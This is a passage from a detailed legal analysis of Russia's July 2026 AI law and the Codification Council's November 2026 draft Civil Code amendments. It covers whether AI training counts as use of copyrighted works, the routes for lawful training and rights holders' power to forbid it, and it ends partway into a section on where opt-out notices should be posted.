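# Russia's draft copyright rules for AI training and the dropped payment for past use

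## The July 2026 AI law and its conflict with the Civil Code

On 12 November 2026 Russia's presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation (the Codification Council) backed draft amendments to the Civil Code on the use of copyright works to train artificial intelligence. It rejected a variant that would have made AI developers pay rights holders once for works they had already trained on. The Russian business daily Vedomosti (Ведомости) reported this in *Правообладатели не получат ретроспективные выплаты за обучение ИИ на их контенте* (2026), citing two people who knew the outcome of the meeting and a third close to the presidential administration. Much of the public detail about the draft comes from Vedomosti's reporters.

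The draft responds to a law that Russia passed four months earlier, Federal Law No. 243-FZ of July 2026, on supporting the development of AI technologies (the AI law). The law allows the developers of certain Russian models to train on protected works without the owners' consent and does not require them to pay. The Council objects that under the Civil Code, only the Code itself can limit copyright in this way. Its draft would regulate such training in the Code and require payment for it.

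### Copyright under the Civil Code

Part Four of the Civil Code is Russia's main statute on intellectual property. Copyright under it needs no registration. It arises when the author gives a work some objective form, such as a text, speech, picture or recording, as the patent attorney Maria Moish explained in Ведомости's *Использовать данные для обучения ИИ можно будет без разрешения их владельца* (2026). The central right is the exclusive right, the power to use the work and to allow or forbid others to use it. Authors often pass this right on, so the rights holder may be a publisher, record label, film studio or heir. Performers, record producers and broadcasters have separate rights, which lawyers call related rights. A single pop song can therefore have several owners whose permission matters.

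Articles 1272 to 1280 of the Civil Code list the uses that require neither permission nor payment, though the user must name the author and the source. Evgeny Sukhanov, a jurist at Moscow State University, stresses in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте и гражданско-правовые проблемы цифровизации* (Суханов, 2026) that this list is closed, so any use not on it needs consent. The list has no separate entry for AI training.

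Training a model means running a very large quantity of text, images or sound through software that adjusts the model's numerical parameters step by step until they capture the patterns in the material. It is not obvious whether this counts as using a work in the legal sense. Moish thought that training itself does not infringe copyright, because it analyses works and does not reproduce them, but that a developer who stores works for later training needs the author's consent. If she is right, a cautious developer needs a legal basis for copying works at least as much as for analysing them.

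### What the AI law permits

According to Mail.ru's summary of the signed text, Article 10 of the AI law lets developers process the information in books, films, music and other protected works without infringing copyright or related rights, if they do so only to train a "sovereign" or "national" model. They may use computers to extract, compare and classify information and analyse its patterns, and may record data in the computer's memory for a short time.

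A developer can qualify either by lawfully obtaining a copy of the work or by using a work that is already public and open to analysis without technical barriers.

The two conditions are joined by "or", so a developer needs to meet only one. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note on the text passed by the lower house of parliament, treats the second condition as a ban on bypassing paywalls, subscriptions and other protection. But a developer who buys an e-book seems to meet the first condition, whatever barriers the publisher sets for others. On that reading, a publisher cannot keep a book out of training once it is on sale. The text contains no rule on payment, and Denuo's lawyers assume that the use is free.

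Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Codification Council, made this complaint at a legal forum in Kazan in September. He said that once you have lawfully acquired a work, AI can "eat" it, and the rights of authors, television companies and newspapers no longer count, according to *Крашенинников в Казани* (2026), a report by Tatarstan's news agency, Татар-информ. He was overstating it a little, because the exception allows only short-term copying and does not let anyone republish a novel. A training collection that a company keeps on its servers for years may not count as short-term, so even a developer who meets every other condition might have trouble meeting this one.

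The bigger limit is on who can use the exception. The AI law applies only to large foundation models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) defines these as models that serve as a basis for other software, suit a large number of different tasks, and have at least a billion parameters. The law does not cover a recommendation engine or a narrow image classifier. Among foundation models, the exception covers only the sovereign and national ones.

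Both classes of model must come from a Russian legal entity in which the state, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, controls more than half the votes. They must answer users' requests, keep data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia, and pass a check of their compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The Russian developer of a sovereign model must control every stage of the work and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may include foreign components, even another company's foundation model, if they carry an open-source licence. Denuo's lawyers point out that Russian businesses often build on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, so the national class probably matters to more companies.

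The exception covers a model's training, but no one can confirm that the model complies until it exists. A developer who trains on protected works expecting national status, and then fails the check, would apparently have trained without the exception's protection. The law leaves the procedure for granting the status to the government.

The law takes effect in two stages, so accounts of its start date differ. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the general organisational provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, while the rules on training, labelling and the duties of developers of sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. The copyright exception takes effect on the later date, which Krasheninnikov also gave in Kazan for Article 10. When the Council met in November, the exception had been enacted but was not yet in force.

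### From the March bill to the July law

The exception was originally much wider. Vedomosti first reported it on 12 March 2026, from a copy of a government bill, and six days later the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill for comment until 15 April. KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes that version as a general AI law, due to take effect in September 2027, with rules on liability, compulsory labelling and a register of "trusted" models. Its copyright clause would have allowed any developer of any AI model to extract information from protected works for training. The clause also covered patents, and it applied to people who only compile datasets.

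The AI Alliance, an industry body, defended the clause by telling Vedomosti that the Russian market has far less data than the largest foreign platforms, and that development would become impossible without such a rule. A person close to the government's staff described a more modest aim, mainly access to scientific publications, teaching materials and archives that are often closed to developers. The two accounts do not fit together very well, since the Alliance wanted the broadest possible use of material that is already open, while the other source's examples were mostly of closed material. The Alliance also said that owners could still restrict access to particular works, for example by subscription.

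In his article, Sukhanov objected that the March clause let developers use works without a contract, notice to the owner or payment. He added that it did not even require them to name the author, as every free use in the Code does. The Council reached a similar view and rejected the bill on 23 April. According to the Interfax report *Совет по кодификации при президенте отклонил рамочный закон об ИИ*, the Council found that the bill set up parallel rules for relations the Civil Code already governs, and that some of its provisions undermined the foundations of copyright. The Council thought that removing the misplaced private-law provisions would leave only a few public-law provisions, some declarations and a glossary.

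The government dropped the bill's provisions on trusted models, liability and who owns AI output, and it turned compulsory labelling into an option for users. The copyright exception remained but became narrower. It no longer covered patents or mentioned making datasets, and it now applied only to sovereign and national models. The condition on public works also became stricter. Under the March text, a work had to be public "and/or" available for analysis, so availability alone might have been enough.

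*Россия станет бесплатной площадкой для обучения нейросетей* (Antipov, 2026), drawing on the newspaper Kommersant, reported on 7 July that the Russian Book Union, the National Federation of the Music Industry, the Association of Animated Film and several companies were preparing a second round of protest letters. These were addressed to the head of the presidential administration, the prime minister, the speaker of the State Duma (the lower house) and the chairman of its committee on information technology. The associations wrote that the drafters had ignored their April objections and warned that Russia would become a free training ground for AI models. They asked for a role in preparing amendments and for legal terms for licensing works to developers. The music federation also objected that training on songs, lyrics, voices and manner of performance lets a model imitate them, while the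 artists and labels get nothing.

The other side answered that owners kept control. A person involved in drafting the bill said that it now let owners forbid training on their content, and that a developer who ignored the ban would face a claim. The Big Data Association, an industry group, said much the same and added that the clause would not prevent a market in good paid datasets. This reply is weak if the first condition means what it appears to mean, because a technical barrier stops a developer from collecting public pages in bulk but not from buying a copy.

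The bill reached the Duma on 25 June. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, date its third and final reading to 8 July, one day after Antipov's report. By then it was a framework act of 13 articles. The upper house approved it, it went to President Vladimir Putin on 17 July, and the official portal published the signed law on 26 July.

### The Codification Council's objection

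The Council is an advisory body. It examines bills that affect civil law and sends its opinions to the presidential administration, the government and both houses of parliament, which don't have to follow them. The Council rejected the AI bill outright in April 2026, but parliament passed a reduced version in July with the copyright exception still in it. The Council's approval of its own draft in November likewise changed no law. Krasheninnikov also chairs the Duma committee responsible for civil legislation, which may help the draft.

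The Council concludes that the exception conflicts with the Civil Code because it limits exclusive rights but is in a separate law. Article 1229(5) of the Code allows only the Code itself to limit exclusive rights, and Article 44 of the Constitution guarantees the protection of intellectual property. УрБК's *Совет при президенте РФ предложил маркировать материалы, созданные с помощью ИИ* (2026), a regional news agency's report, attributes both points to Krasheninnikov.

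The objection based on Article 1229 is hard to answer, but it concerns only which law the free exception belongs in. Parliament could meet it by copying the exception word for word into Part Four of the Civil Code. A developer might also reply that the Code and the AI law are both federal laws, and that parliament can depart from an earlier statute in a later one. The appeal to the Constitution helps against that reply because the Constitution outranks both statutes, but it proves little on its own. The Code already lists free uses that nobody in this dispute calls unconstitutional, so a general guarantee of protection can hardly mean that every use needs the owner's consent.

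Суханов argues that the closed list of free uses rests on treaties that bind Russia, chiefly the Berne Convention on literary and artistic works, the 1996 copyright treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Under Article 15(4) of the Constitution, a treaty prevails over a conflicting statute, so if the exception breaches those treaties, moving it into the Civil Code would not resolve the conflict. However, he says only that the March clause could hardly count as fully compliant, and he was criticizing the broader March text, which parliament never passed.

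Some rights holders objected to the purpose of the exception. Dmitry Grigoriev, who heads the legal department of the broadcaster European Media Group, argued in Ведомости's *Власти и бизнес дорабатывают регулирование ИИ в интересах правообладателей* (2026) that the Code allows only small limits on intellectual rights, and only for a social purpose, the education of a person and citizen. In his view, feeding content into AI to make money from it later serves only the market. This is a better argument against free training than the one from Article 1229, because it would still apply if the exception moved into the Code.

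The Council does not seem to go that far. Its November draft would also let developers train on works without asking, unless the rights holder has forbidden it, but would make them pay. So the Council must have objected to the July law because it placed a limit on copyright outside the Civil Code, with no payment and no simple way for rights holders to refuse, rather than because it allowed training without consent as such.

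### The president's instruction and the working groups

The Council returned to the subject on 16 July, after the Duma had passed the bill and a day before it went to the president. Lidia Mikheeva, the Council's deputy chair, repeated the objection based on Article 1229. She also objected that the AI law assumes a person can acquire rights in content made with a model, but does not define how much of the creative work has to be theirs. She said the new rules needed to be joined to the Code. Krasheninnikov announced that the Council would prepare amendments by the autumn. Vedomosti reported this account of the meeting, citing people who knew what was discussed.

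In late July, according to the paper's sources, President Putin instructed the government and the organisations concerned to draft amendments that would protect rights holders when developers train AI on their content. In Kazan, Krasheninnikov mentioned an instruction from the Presidential Administration, which may be the same one. Either way, the instruction came within days of the signing of a law that the government had sponsored and was now to help revise.

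Rights holders had already appealed to state bodies. Ведомости's *Техногигантам могут выставить счет за уже произведенное обучение ИИ на контенте*, which reported on the August drafts, quotes the appeal's main complaint that the new rules restrict authors' exclusive rights in favour of AI developers, bypass the Constitution and the Civil Code, and create an "unjustified skew" in the balance of interests. The same report gives an estimate by the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, that authors and other rights holders could lose up to a trillion roubles between 2025 and 2030. The estimate covers losses from the use of AI-generated content, which competes with human work, and does not measure what developers would owe for training.

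The drafting went to a working group at the Codification Council. Its members included Krasheninnikov, Mikheeva and Elena Pavlova, a specialist in intellectual property law at the Alekseev Research Centre for Private Law. Deputy ministers from both sides of the argument also sat on it, Zhanna Alekseeva from the culture ministry and Ivan Lebedev from the digital development ministry. Another member, Igor Drozdov, deputy chairman of the state development corporation VEB.RF, had proposed collective management of AI training rights in June. A second group, "Media Industry and Copyright", worked under the government's subcommission on AI and gathered proposals from business. Lebedev led a third group, on regulation and administrative barriers, which planned to review the Council's drafts on 19 August.

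Krasheninnikov told Vedomosti that members of his group were still looking for common ground, and he hoped to have proposals by the end of September. The August drafts had already made the main change by taking the exception out of the AI law and regulating training in the Civil Code. The text that went before the Council in November kept this approach. On the eve of the meeting, Ведомости's *Власти обсуждают регулирование ИИ для правообладателей* (2026) reported that the AI law would provide only that the grounds for using content to train sovereign and national models "are determined by civil legislation". The draft would also require AI-generated material to be labelled and recognise rights in such material only where a human has made a creative contribution.

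The draft still has to go to the State Duma, as Sostav's *Правообладатели не получат компенсации за обучение нейросетей на их произведениях* noted. It is planned to start on 1 March 2027, the same day the July exception is due to take effect. If parliament passes the draft in time, the right to train on protected works for free, which the rights holders have fought since April, will never take effect.

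## Which parts of AI training the draft counts as use of a work

The exclusive right covers only the use of a work, so a duty to pay for AI training makes sense only if training involves use. The draft would address this in a new Article 1245.1 of the Civil Code. The news agency URBC (УрБК), reporting on the November meeting, lists four operations that would count as use when done for the "training and operation" of neural networks: digitising a work, converting it to machine-readable form, storing it and processing it. The article would apply to related rights as well as copyright.

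Vedomosti reported that the August drafts treated training itself as a way of using works. The November wording breaks training into steps, some of which the current Code covers much more clearly than others.

### From a printed novel to a model's parameters

A developer who wants to train AI on a novel that exists only in print has to scan it, because a computer can analyse words, pictures or melodies only in binary code, as the lawyer Maria Samartseva (2025) explains in *Use of Copyrighted Works in Machine Learning for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The scan is a complete copy of the book. Article 1270(2) of the Code treats recording a work on an electronic medium as reproduction, which is one of the acts reserved to the rights holder. Digitising the novel, unlike buying or reading it, therefore already counts as use, and Article 1245.1 would only confirm this.

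When material is already online, the copying starts at collection. *Copyright Borders in the Era of AI*, a study by a jurist at Moscow State University (Vorozhevich, 2026), identifies the main method as scraping, in which a program visits web pages and saves what it finds. The saved page is also a copy under Article 1270. URBC's list of four operations does not include collection, but this probably makes no difference, since a developer can hardly collect a text without storing it.

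The next step is conversion. Software recognises the letters in the scan, and the developer filters out poor material and removes duplicates. A program called a tokeniser then splits the text into short units, or tokens, and gives each a number. Vorozhevich notes that by this point developers have ordinary copies on disk and in working memory, along with the token sequences. A token sequence seems to be a copy too, because the same tokeniser can normally turn it back into the text. The draft would remove any doubt by listing conversion separately.

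The developer then stores the result, often as part of a very large collection. Vorozhevich's example is the Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, which combined 22 smaller collections. One held nearly five million biomedical articles and another, Books3, held the full text of books. She reads Article 1270 as covering storage in computer memory. Arguably, though, its wording concerns the act of recording a work, so keeping an old file is not a new use. Under Article 1245.1, storage would be a separate use, which could affect collections that developers built before the start date.

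During the training run, software loads pieces of the collection into working memory, processes them and overwrites them, so copies exist here too, but only briefly. Under the present Code, a temporary recording is not reproduction if it is an integral and essential part of a technical process, has no economic significance of its own, and serves only a lawful use of the work or an intermediary's transmission of it. A developer could try to rely on this exception, but it applies only if the use is already lawful, which is the point in dispute. The July law avoids the problem for sovereign and national models by expressly allowing short-term recording. The draft would apparently count processing as use however briefly the copy lasted, which is a bigger change than any it makes to the earlier steps.

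The last step is adjusting the parameters. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software measures the error, works out how much each parameter contributed to it, and shifts each parameter slightly. It repeats this across the whole collection. The result is an enormous table of numbers that nobody can read, and the developer could in theory delete the original texts. The table usually contains no copy of the novel, and no act listed in Article 1270 obviously covers the adjustment. That list is open, however, so a court could still recognise a use it does not name. "Processing" in the draft probably covers the adjustment too. The question matters little, because a developer cannot adjust parameters on a novel without first loading it.

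The draft lists the steps separately, so a person could use a work in the legal sense without training a model. For example, a contractor who scans books for a developer digitises them for training, as does a company that assembles datasets for sale. A library that scans the same books to preserve them would still fall under the ordinary rules on reproduction, at least until it gives the scans to a developer.

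### The argument that training is not a use

Artem Nikiforov (2025), in *Reproducing or Data Mining*, makes a detailed case that training falls outside Article 1270. He gives two affiliations, the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences and the technology company Yandex, which trains models of its own. He reports no conflict of interest and no sponsor. His conclusion is nevertheless very close to Yandex's public position. The argument goes roughly like this:

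1. Copyright protects the form of a work and leaves the ideas, methods and regularities behind that form free.
2. Training extracts those regularities. The finished parameters reflect the structure of the data and do not contain the data.
3. Nobody reads, watches or listens to the work during training, and nobody puts it to its ordinary function.
4. An act is a use only if it reproduces the protected form, lets a person perceive the work or exploits its function.

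If all four are true, training is not a use and the developer owes nothing for it.

The first premise holds because Article 1259 of the Code excludes ideas, principles and methods from copyright. The third also holds for an ordinary training run.

The second is right about most of what a model learns. Nikiforov compares training to the way people learn a book's ideas and techniques without memorising every page, though he grants that human learning is more complex. Sukhanov is suspicious of such language and complains that the drafters of the March bill seem to have taken the word "training" literally, out of a habit of humanising machines. The comparison is weak here because training a model requires stored copies of the works, which a student reading library books does not need.

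Nikiforov also makes tokenisation sound more abstract than it is. The tokenisers of large language models generally keep the whole text, including word endings and small words. In his account of how a chatbot handles a request, tokenisation reduces the sentence to the basic forms of its main words and discards the rest. If software treated training texts this way, the tokens would be something like an index to the novel.

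The fourth premise is the hardest to defend because Article 1270 counts recording a work in computer memory as reproduction, even if nobody opens the file.

Nikiforov answers this by separating training itself from the copying that precedes it. But he also recommends that the law allow temporary copies without the rights holder's consent where data analysis requires them, which would have little point if such copies were clearly lawful already. He also wants developers to be able to train on closed data without negotiating with each rights holder, except where rights holders have prepared a database specially for AI training. He therefore shows, at most, that adjusting the parameters is not a use, and developers would still have to justify the scans, the saved pages and the stored collection.

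### The argument from the copies

The opposing argument is based on copying and depends little on what a model learns. A developer copies whole works to disks and into memory, which the Code classes as reproduction. Reproduction needs the rights holder's consent unless one of the Code's free uses applies. Under this argument, none of them does, so training without consent infringes the exclusive right.

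Vorozhevich largely takes this view of the present law. For the second premise, she cites the agreed statements to the World Intellectual Property Organization's 1996 Copyright Treaty, under which storing a protected work in digital form is reproduction under the Berne Convention. She sees a significant risk that a court would find infringement, because the closed list of free uses does not include AI training.

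Lawyers disagree about the exceptions. Kirill Nikitin of the law firm VEGAS LEX told Kommersant in March that he saw nothing in the current Code to prevent training, since it allows some uses of works, for instance for scientific purposes. That seems optimistic, because the Code lets people quote for scientific purposes only to the extent that the purpose of the quotation justifies. A court would have to read this very broadly to allow copying entire libraries to build a commercial chatbot.

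Rights holders usually add that developers copy for profit. Nikita Danilov, who represents the National Federation of the Music Industry, told Vedomosti that a work's being available online does not permit its commercial use, and that free training would turn content that producers have paid for into raw material for AI that then competes with them. Article 1270 applies with or without a profit motive, so profit does not affect whether training counts as use, but it helps explain why a developer should pay. A person can also agree with most of Nikiforov's description of the technology and still want developers to pay. Mikhail Semenov, a lawyer at the cloud company Cloud.ru, accepts that a trained model does not keep works as separate files and that their content turns into parameters, but he thinks that commercial use of works in training calls for remuneration, according to the business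 magazine Inc. Russia.

Vorozhevich thinks that training involves reproduction, but she wants the Code to allow it without consent or payment. She argues that developers cannot find the owners of everything in a dataset or get their consent. Works whose copyright has expired are no substitute, she says, because a model trained only on old texts would not keep up with changes in the language. She also opposes a fee because she thinks it could reduce investment in the technology. Her proposed exception would cover openly available material and closed databases that the developer has lawfully accessed, provided that no person perceives the works in the process.

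Samartseva would also allow free use, but only for training, and would require the rights holder's consent when someone uses AI output commercially. This distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot sold by subscription, because the company trains the model in order to sell its answers. If every paid answer counts as commercial use, the free exception would do little to help most developers.

Sukhanov, who was criticizing the March bill, opposes broad free use without a contract. Payment in place of consent might not satisfy him.

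Of these four authors, only Nikiforov argues that training is not a use. Samartseva and Vorozhevich ask for a new exception, which is necessary only if training would otherwise need consent. This makes the definition in Article 1245.1 less radical than developers suggest. The Council's decision to require payment for this use is more contestable, and both Samartseva and Vorozhevich advise against it, at least for training itself.

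### Yandex's line between training and generation

Developers would rather have infringement assessed when a model answers a user than when it is trained. A Yandex representative told Vedomosti in August that training on lawfully obtained and publicly available information should not in itself count as infringement, because a model analyses large bodies of data and does not reproduce individual works. In Yandex's view, the risk to rights holders arises at generation, for example through plagiarism or excessive quotation. The AI Alliance, whose members include Yandex, Sber and VK, similarly wrote in its letter to Krasheninnikov of 27 August that models identify statistical patterns in large bodies of data.

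This works well for an ordinary answer that resembles no particular book, but less well for memorisation, where the parameters fix a specific text closely enough for the model to repeat it. Vorozhevich, drawing on the US Copyright Office, explains that memorisation depends among other things on how often a text appears in the data, how often the model trains on it and how unusual it is. A model can learn the specific appearance of a well-known character or the lyrics of a song rather than a more general pattern. Developers remove duplicates from the data partly to reduce memorisation.

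Some specialists doubt that models memorise works on any scale. Roman Dushkin, an AI specialist, told Kommersant that if you ask any large language model to start writing "Crime and Punishment", you will not get the novel's opening words. The example is odd, because the novel is long out of copyright and its first page appears online in so many copies that a model is likely to memorise it. Dushkin also said that nobody can show that a given parameter is responsible for the words of a given work. This is true, but a compressed file is still a copy of a text even though no single byte in it stands for a particular sentence.

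Suppose a model has memorised a song, and a user asks for the lyrics and gets them. Under Yandex's position, the rights holder has a claim because the answer reproduces the song. But the model could produce the lyrics before anyone asked. If software can recover the song from the parameters, the copy must have been made during training. Article 1270 covers copies of a work or part of it "in any material form", which seems broad enough to include a copy in the parameters. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which Germany's music rights society brought over song lyrics, a Munich court ruled under German law in November 2025 that there were copies in the model as well as in its answers.

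Vorozhevich would draw the line where Yandex does. Her exception would excuse memorisation inside the model but treat an answer that repeats significant parts of a work as an infringement. That is a reasonable rule for parliament to consider. Yandex's position is much weaker as an account of current law, because it leaves out the copies made before training and, in the case of the song, probably one made during it.

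Even as policy, it leaves rights holders with a remedy that is hard to use. Roman Lukyanov of the Association of Lawyers of Russia told CNews that using an AI answer can infringe copyright, including when the answer contains source material that the model has not reworked. He added that holding the user liable would be practically impossible, because the user does not know what data the model drew on. Vorozhevich would let courts hold the developer or the user responsible, depending on the circumstances. That would help rights holders, but they would still have to discover that a user's prompt had produced the text.

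Yandex also points to the source links it is adding to its services. Links are useful when the system looks up a document and bases its answer on it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. They do little for memorised text, such as a verse, because the model produces it from its parameters rather than from a web page. A developer using retrieval may keep the documents in its own database, which Vorozhevich also counts as reproduction. The draft seems to cover this storage through the word "operation", because the company stores and processes works to run the model even if it never trains the model on them.

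The larger disagreement is about answers that copy nothing. If a developer trains a model on ten thousand detective novels and the model writes a new one that repeats no sentence from any of them, Yandex's view is that nobody owes the novelists anything, even if many readers switch to the new book. Under the draft, the developer has used all ten thousand novels, and remuneration could be due whatever the model later writes. Krasheninnikov raised this kind of case three days before the November meeting. According to Interfax, he asked reporters whether AI that has "gobbled up" your article has to deal with you in some way or can simply return the article in another form. Article 1245.1 would answer the first part of his question, since taking in the article would be a use. Whether the new version infringes would still depend mainly on the ordinary rules about copying and adapting works.

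### Which models and developers the definition reaches

The amendments to the Civil Code apply much more broadly than the July exception. The August drafts used the general term "AI models", and Vedomosti concluded that the duty to pay could extend to all developers and anyone else who trains or fine-tunes such systems. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material, usually to suit it to a particular job.

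The November text appears to be just as broad. According to URBC, Article 1245.1 refers to neural networks in general. The accompanying amendment to the AI law mentions sovereign and national models and leaves their training to the Code. It probably mentions these two classes because the AI law's exception covers only them, so the Council had to redirect only that rule to the Code. The amendment therefore doesn't seem to limit the whole scheme to those classes.

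This would both help and hurt smaller developers. A company that trains a narrow image classifier does not benefit from the July exception. Under the draft, it would clearly count as using the pictures in its dataset, but it could do so lawfully in the ways the draft allows, without having to qualify as the maker of a national model.

The position of a firm that fine-tunes an existing model is less clear. If it trains an open Chinese model further on five hundred Russian textbooks, it digitises, stores and processes those textbooks, so it uses them. It seems unlikely to owe anything for the millions of works behind the original model, because somebody else handled those. But if the original parameters contain memorised passages, a rights holder might argue that the firm copies those passages whenever it copies the model. The draft's four operations, as URBC reports them, do not settle whether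 this counts as use.

"Operation" could also cover businesses that don't train AI models. For example, an office that loads journal articles into a chatbot so that employees can ask questions about them is storing and processing works to run a neural network. The reported wording seems to cover that office, though the Council may have meant only the companies that build and provide AI services.

### Training outside Russia

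The published accounts of the draft mention no special rule for training abroad, so the general rules of the Code would apply. Under Article 1231, the exclusive rights that the Code and Russia's treaties establish have effect on Russian territory. If an American company scrapes Russian newspapers, stores them in California and trains a model there, all four operations take place outside Russia, and Article 1245.1 would probably not apply to them. The newspapers would have to rely on American law. When the training happens in Russia, the treaties generally require Russia to protect foreign works.

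The draft is harder to apply to a foreign company that trains its model abroad and then offers a chatbot to Russian users. If the chatbot reproduces a protected article for a reader in Russia, a claim over that answer could have a good basis in Russian law, though the training would still have happened abroad. A rights holder might be able to rely on the word "operation" if the service stores works to answer Russian users, but a court would have to decide where a use takes place when the server and the reader are in different countries.

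The AI Alliance's complaint about competition is strongest here. In its letter to Krasheninnikov, the Alliance argued that the rules could leave Russian developers worse off than foreign ones, because the authorities would have more difficulty applying comparable requirements to foreign models. Some Russian developers also could not avoid the rules by moving their servers abroad, because sovereign and national models must keep their data in Russia.

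The payment would fall most heavily on sovereign models, which state policy intends to be the most independent of foreign technology. When a national model builds on a foreign one, the expensive first round of training took place abroad and probably outside the draft's reach, so the Russian developer would pay only for the works it added. A sovereign model has no foreign base, so its whole training collection would fall under Article 1245.1. How much this matters depends on the rates, which the government has yet to set.

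### Copying for personal purposes

The draft would also amend Article 1273, which lets a private person copy a lawfully published work for personal purposes, where necessary, without permission or payment. One exception is computer programs, which users may copy only within the narrower limits of Article 1280, for example to make a backup. URBC describes the amendment as a clarification of Article 1273 for computer programs and software complexes, "including AI models".

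The amendment would probably add AI models to the existing ban on freely copying computer programs at home. If so, it would protect developers and have nothing to do with the works in their training data. It might not change much, since Nikiforov and Sukhanov both already regard AI as a kind of computer program. But a file of parameters is not obviously a program in the usual sense of a set of instructions, so naming models in the Code would prevent an argument about whether the ban covers them.

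The amendment could conceivably have the opposite effect and stop people from relying on private copying when they feed works into a model. For example, an amateur musician might copy the songs from her CDs and fine-tune a small model on them at home. Today the copying looks like free personal use. Article 1245.1 would class it as use for training, and if Article 1273 no longer covered it, she could owe remuneration for a model that never leaves her computer. The Council probably did not have such cases in mind, and an attempt to collect would be surprising.

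## Three lawful routes to training, and the author's right to forbid it

If digitising, storing and processing a novel for AI training all count as use, a developer needs a legal ground for them. According to URBC, the draft would let a developer sign a contract with the rights holder, rely on the rights holder's public statement that anyone may use the work for free, or use the work without consent and pay for it. The rights holder could rule out this last option by posting a notice on a website.

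Suppose a novelist published a book in 2021 and still owns the exclusive right in it. Shops sell it as an e-book, and a Russian company wants to train a language model on it. What the company may do, and what it owes her, depends mostly on what she has done beforehand. (If she had transferred the exclusive right to her publisher, the publisher would make these choices, and she could not forbid training over its head.)

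### A contract with the rights holder

The company and the novelist can make a contract that lets it train on her book, either for free or for a price they set themselves. Any payment goes directly to her. They can also agree on terms that the other routes don't provide, such as a clean text file for the company or a ban on the model writing sequels about her characters. The contract binds only the two of them, so a second developer needs its own contract or another legal ground.

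Rights holders can already license their works this way, but the draft rules would change their bargaining position. Today, a developer who accepts that training needs consent has to get it from the novelist or leave her book out. Under the draft rules, the developer could pay the official rate without negotiating. The novelist could hardly ask for much more than that rate unless she had already forbidden training or could offer something the developer could not get elsewhere, such as unpublished drafts. Forbidding training is therefore useful even to rights holders who would be happy to license their work.

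So far there is not much of a market for training licences in Russia. First Music Publishing, a Russian company that works with the singer Leonid Agutin's catalogue, among others, told Inc. Russia that AI developers had not approached it for permission, and the head of ON Label described a similar experience. Abroad, Warner Music Group made a deal with the AI music company Suno in 2025, and Universal Music Group made one with Suno's competitor Udio. The Universal deal covers recordings and publishing rights for a platform that trains on licensed music.

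Nikita Danilov of the National Federation of the Music Industry thinks contracts could cover nearly all the music a developer needs. He told Kommersant in August that one company's catalogue makes up about 60–70% of the music available in Russia (the published transcript garbles the company's name). Three to five more large rights holders would bring the total to about 90%. The biggest Russian AI developers also have affiliated streaming services, which already hold licences from the rights holders, so he sees no difficulty in extending those agreements to training.

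Danilov's argument is fairly convincing for recorded music, though he gives no source for the percentages and speaks for the industry that would sell the licences. A label can license only the rights it owns, so if its contracts with performers and songwriters don't cover AI training, it would need their permission first. The argument doesn't apply to text, because no five publishers own 90% of what Russians have written online, where a single forum thread may have forty authors.

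### A public statement that anyone may use the work

The novelist might want as many people as possible to use her book. Article 1233(5) of the Civil Code already lets a rights holder announce on a federal agency's website that anyone may use a work for free, on conditions and for a period that she chooses. The announcement lasts five years if she names no period, and she cannot withdraw it or tighten its terms while it lasts. Any developer could then train on the novel without contacting her. Putting some chapters online does not count as making this announcement.

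She should think hard before doing this, because she presumably could not forbid further training until the period ran out, even if two years later a developer started selling a model that writes passable imitations of her books.

Vedomosti and URBC call this route an open licence in their reports of the November meeting, but the Code uses that term for something different. Under the Code, an open licence is a contract that a user accepts by starting to use the work, as with Creative Commons licences. Article 1233(5) expressly does not apply to open licences. The difference may not matter much for free training, because an open licence is still a contract and would seem to fall under the contract route. But the developer would have to follow the licence's conditions. Many Creative Commons licences require users to name the author, which seems hard to do for a chatbot trained on ten million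 texts.

Probably few professional authors will open their works. The musician Dmitry Filatov, of the duo Filatov & Karas, told Kommersant that he would eventually let developers train on his music, but not as charity for tech giants. The route suits people who want readers more than royalties, such as researchers, public agencies and some bloggers.

### Use without consent, in return for remuneration

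If the novelist does nothing, the company may train on her book without asking her. It has to pay an accredited collective management organisation at rates the government would set, and the organisation is meant to pass her share on to her. The same applies if she has never heard of the draft, or if she has died and her heirs do not know they own the right.

Most works would probably fall under this route, because most rights holders will never sign a contract with an AI company or post a notice. Maxim Ali, a partner at the law firm Comply, described it to Kommersant as a mechanism that forcibly allows others to use your rights and may give you some payments in exchange. His description is roughly right for rights holders who don't know they can forbid training, but too strong for those who do.

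Inc. Russia writes that a developer could choose among the three routes, but the rights holder decides which are open. The developer can train for free only if the rights holder has publicly allowed it, and can pay the official rate only if the rights holder has not forbidden use without consent.

The reported outlines of the paid route do not repeat the July exception's conditions on how a developer obtains a work, so the company might be able to download the novel from a pirate library and then pay the standard remuneration. The Council is unlikely to want this, but its draft needs to rule it out, especially as developers often say they take material from "open sources". Nadezhda Boychevski of ON Label told Inc. Russia that these may include pirate sites where anyone can listen without registering. Andrei Krichevsky, who chairs a Russian centre for the circulation of creative rights, proposed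 a fix in August. According to Vedomosti, he wanted the law simply to permit the use of "lawfully obtained works".

### Forbidding training, and where to post the notice

Suppose instead that the novelist posts a notice on the accredited organisation's website forbidding the use of her book. The company must then leave the book out, even if it offers the standard remuneration. If it trains on the book anyway, it infringes her exclusive right and she can sue. She could presumably still sell a licence to a developer she likes, since the notice should forbid only use without her consent.

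This would give her more control than a technical barrier does under the July law, because the notice would cover the novel however the developer got it, even by buying the e-book.

The outcome is less clear if she posts the notice after the company has trained on her book. Article 1245.1 counts storage as a separate use, so the company would probably have to delete the novel from its collection and leave it out of later training runs. But it could not easily remove what the existing model had learned from the book. Krasheninnikov speaks of an "unconditional right" to forbid, which a novelist could read as a right to make the company retrain the model. A developer would answer that the training was lawful when it happened. The developer's reading seems more likely, but the published outlines do not address the point.

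The Council's working group changed its mind twice about where the notice should go:

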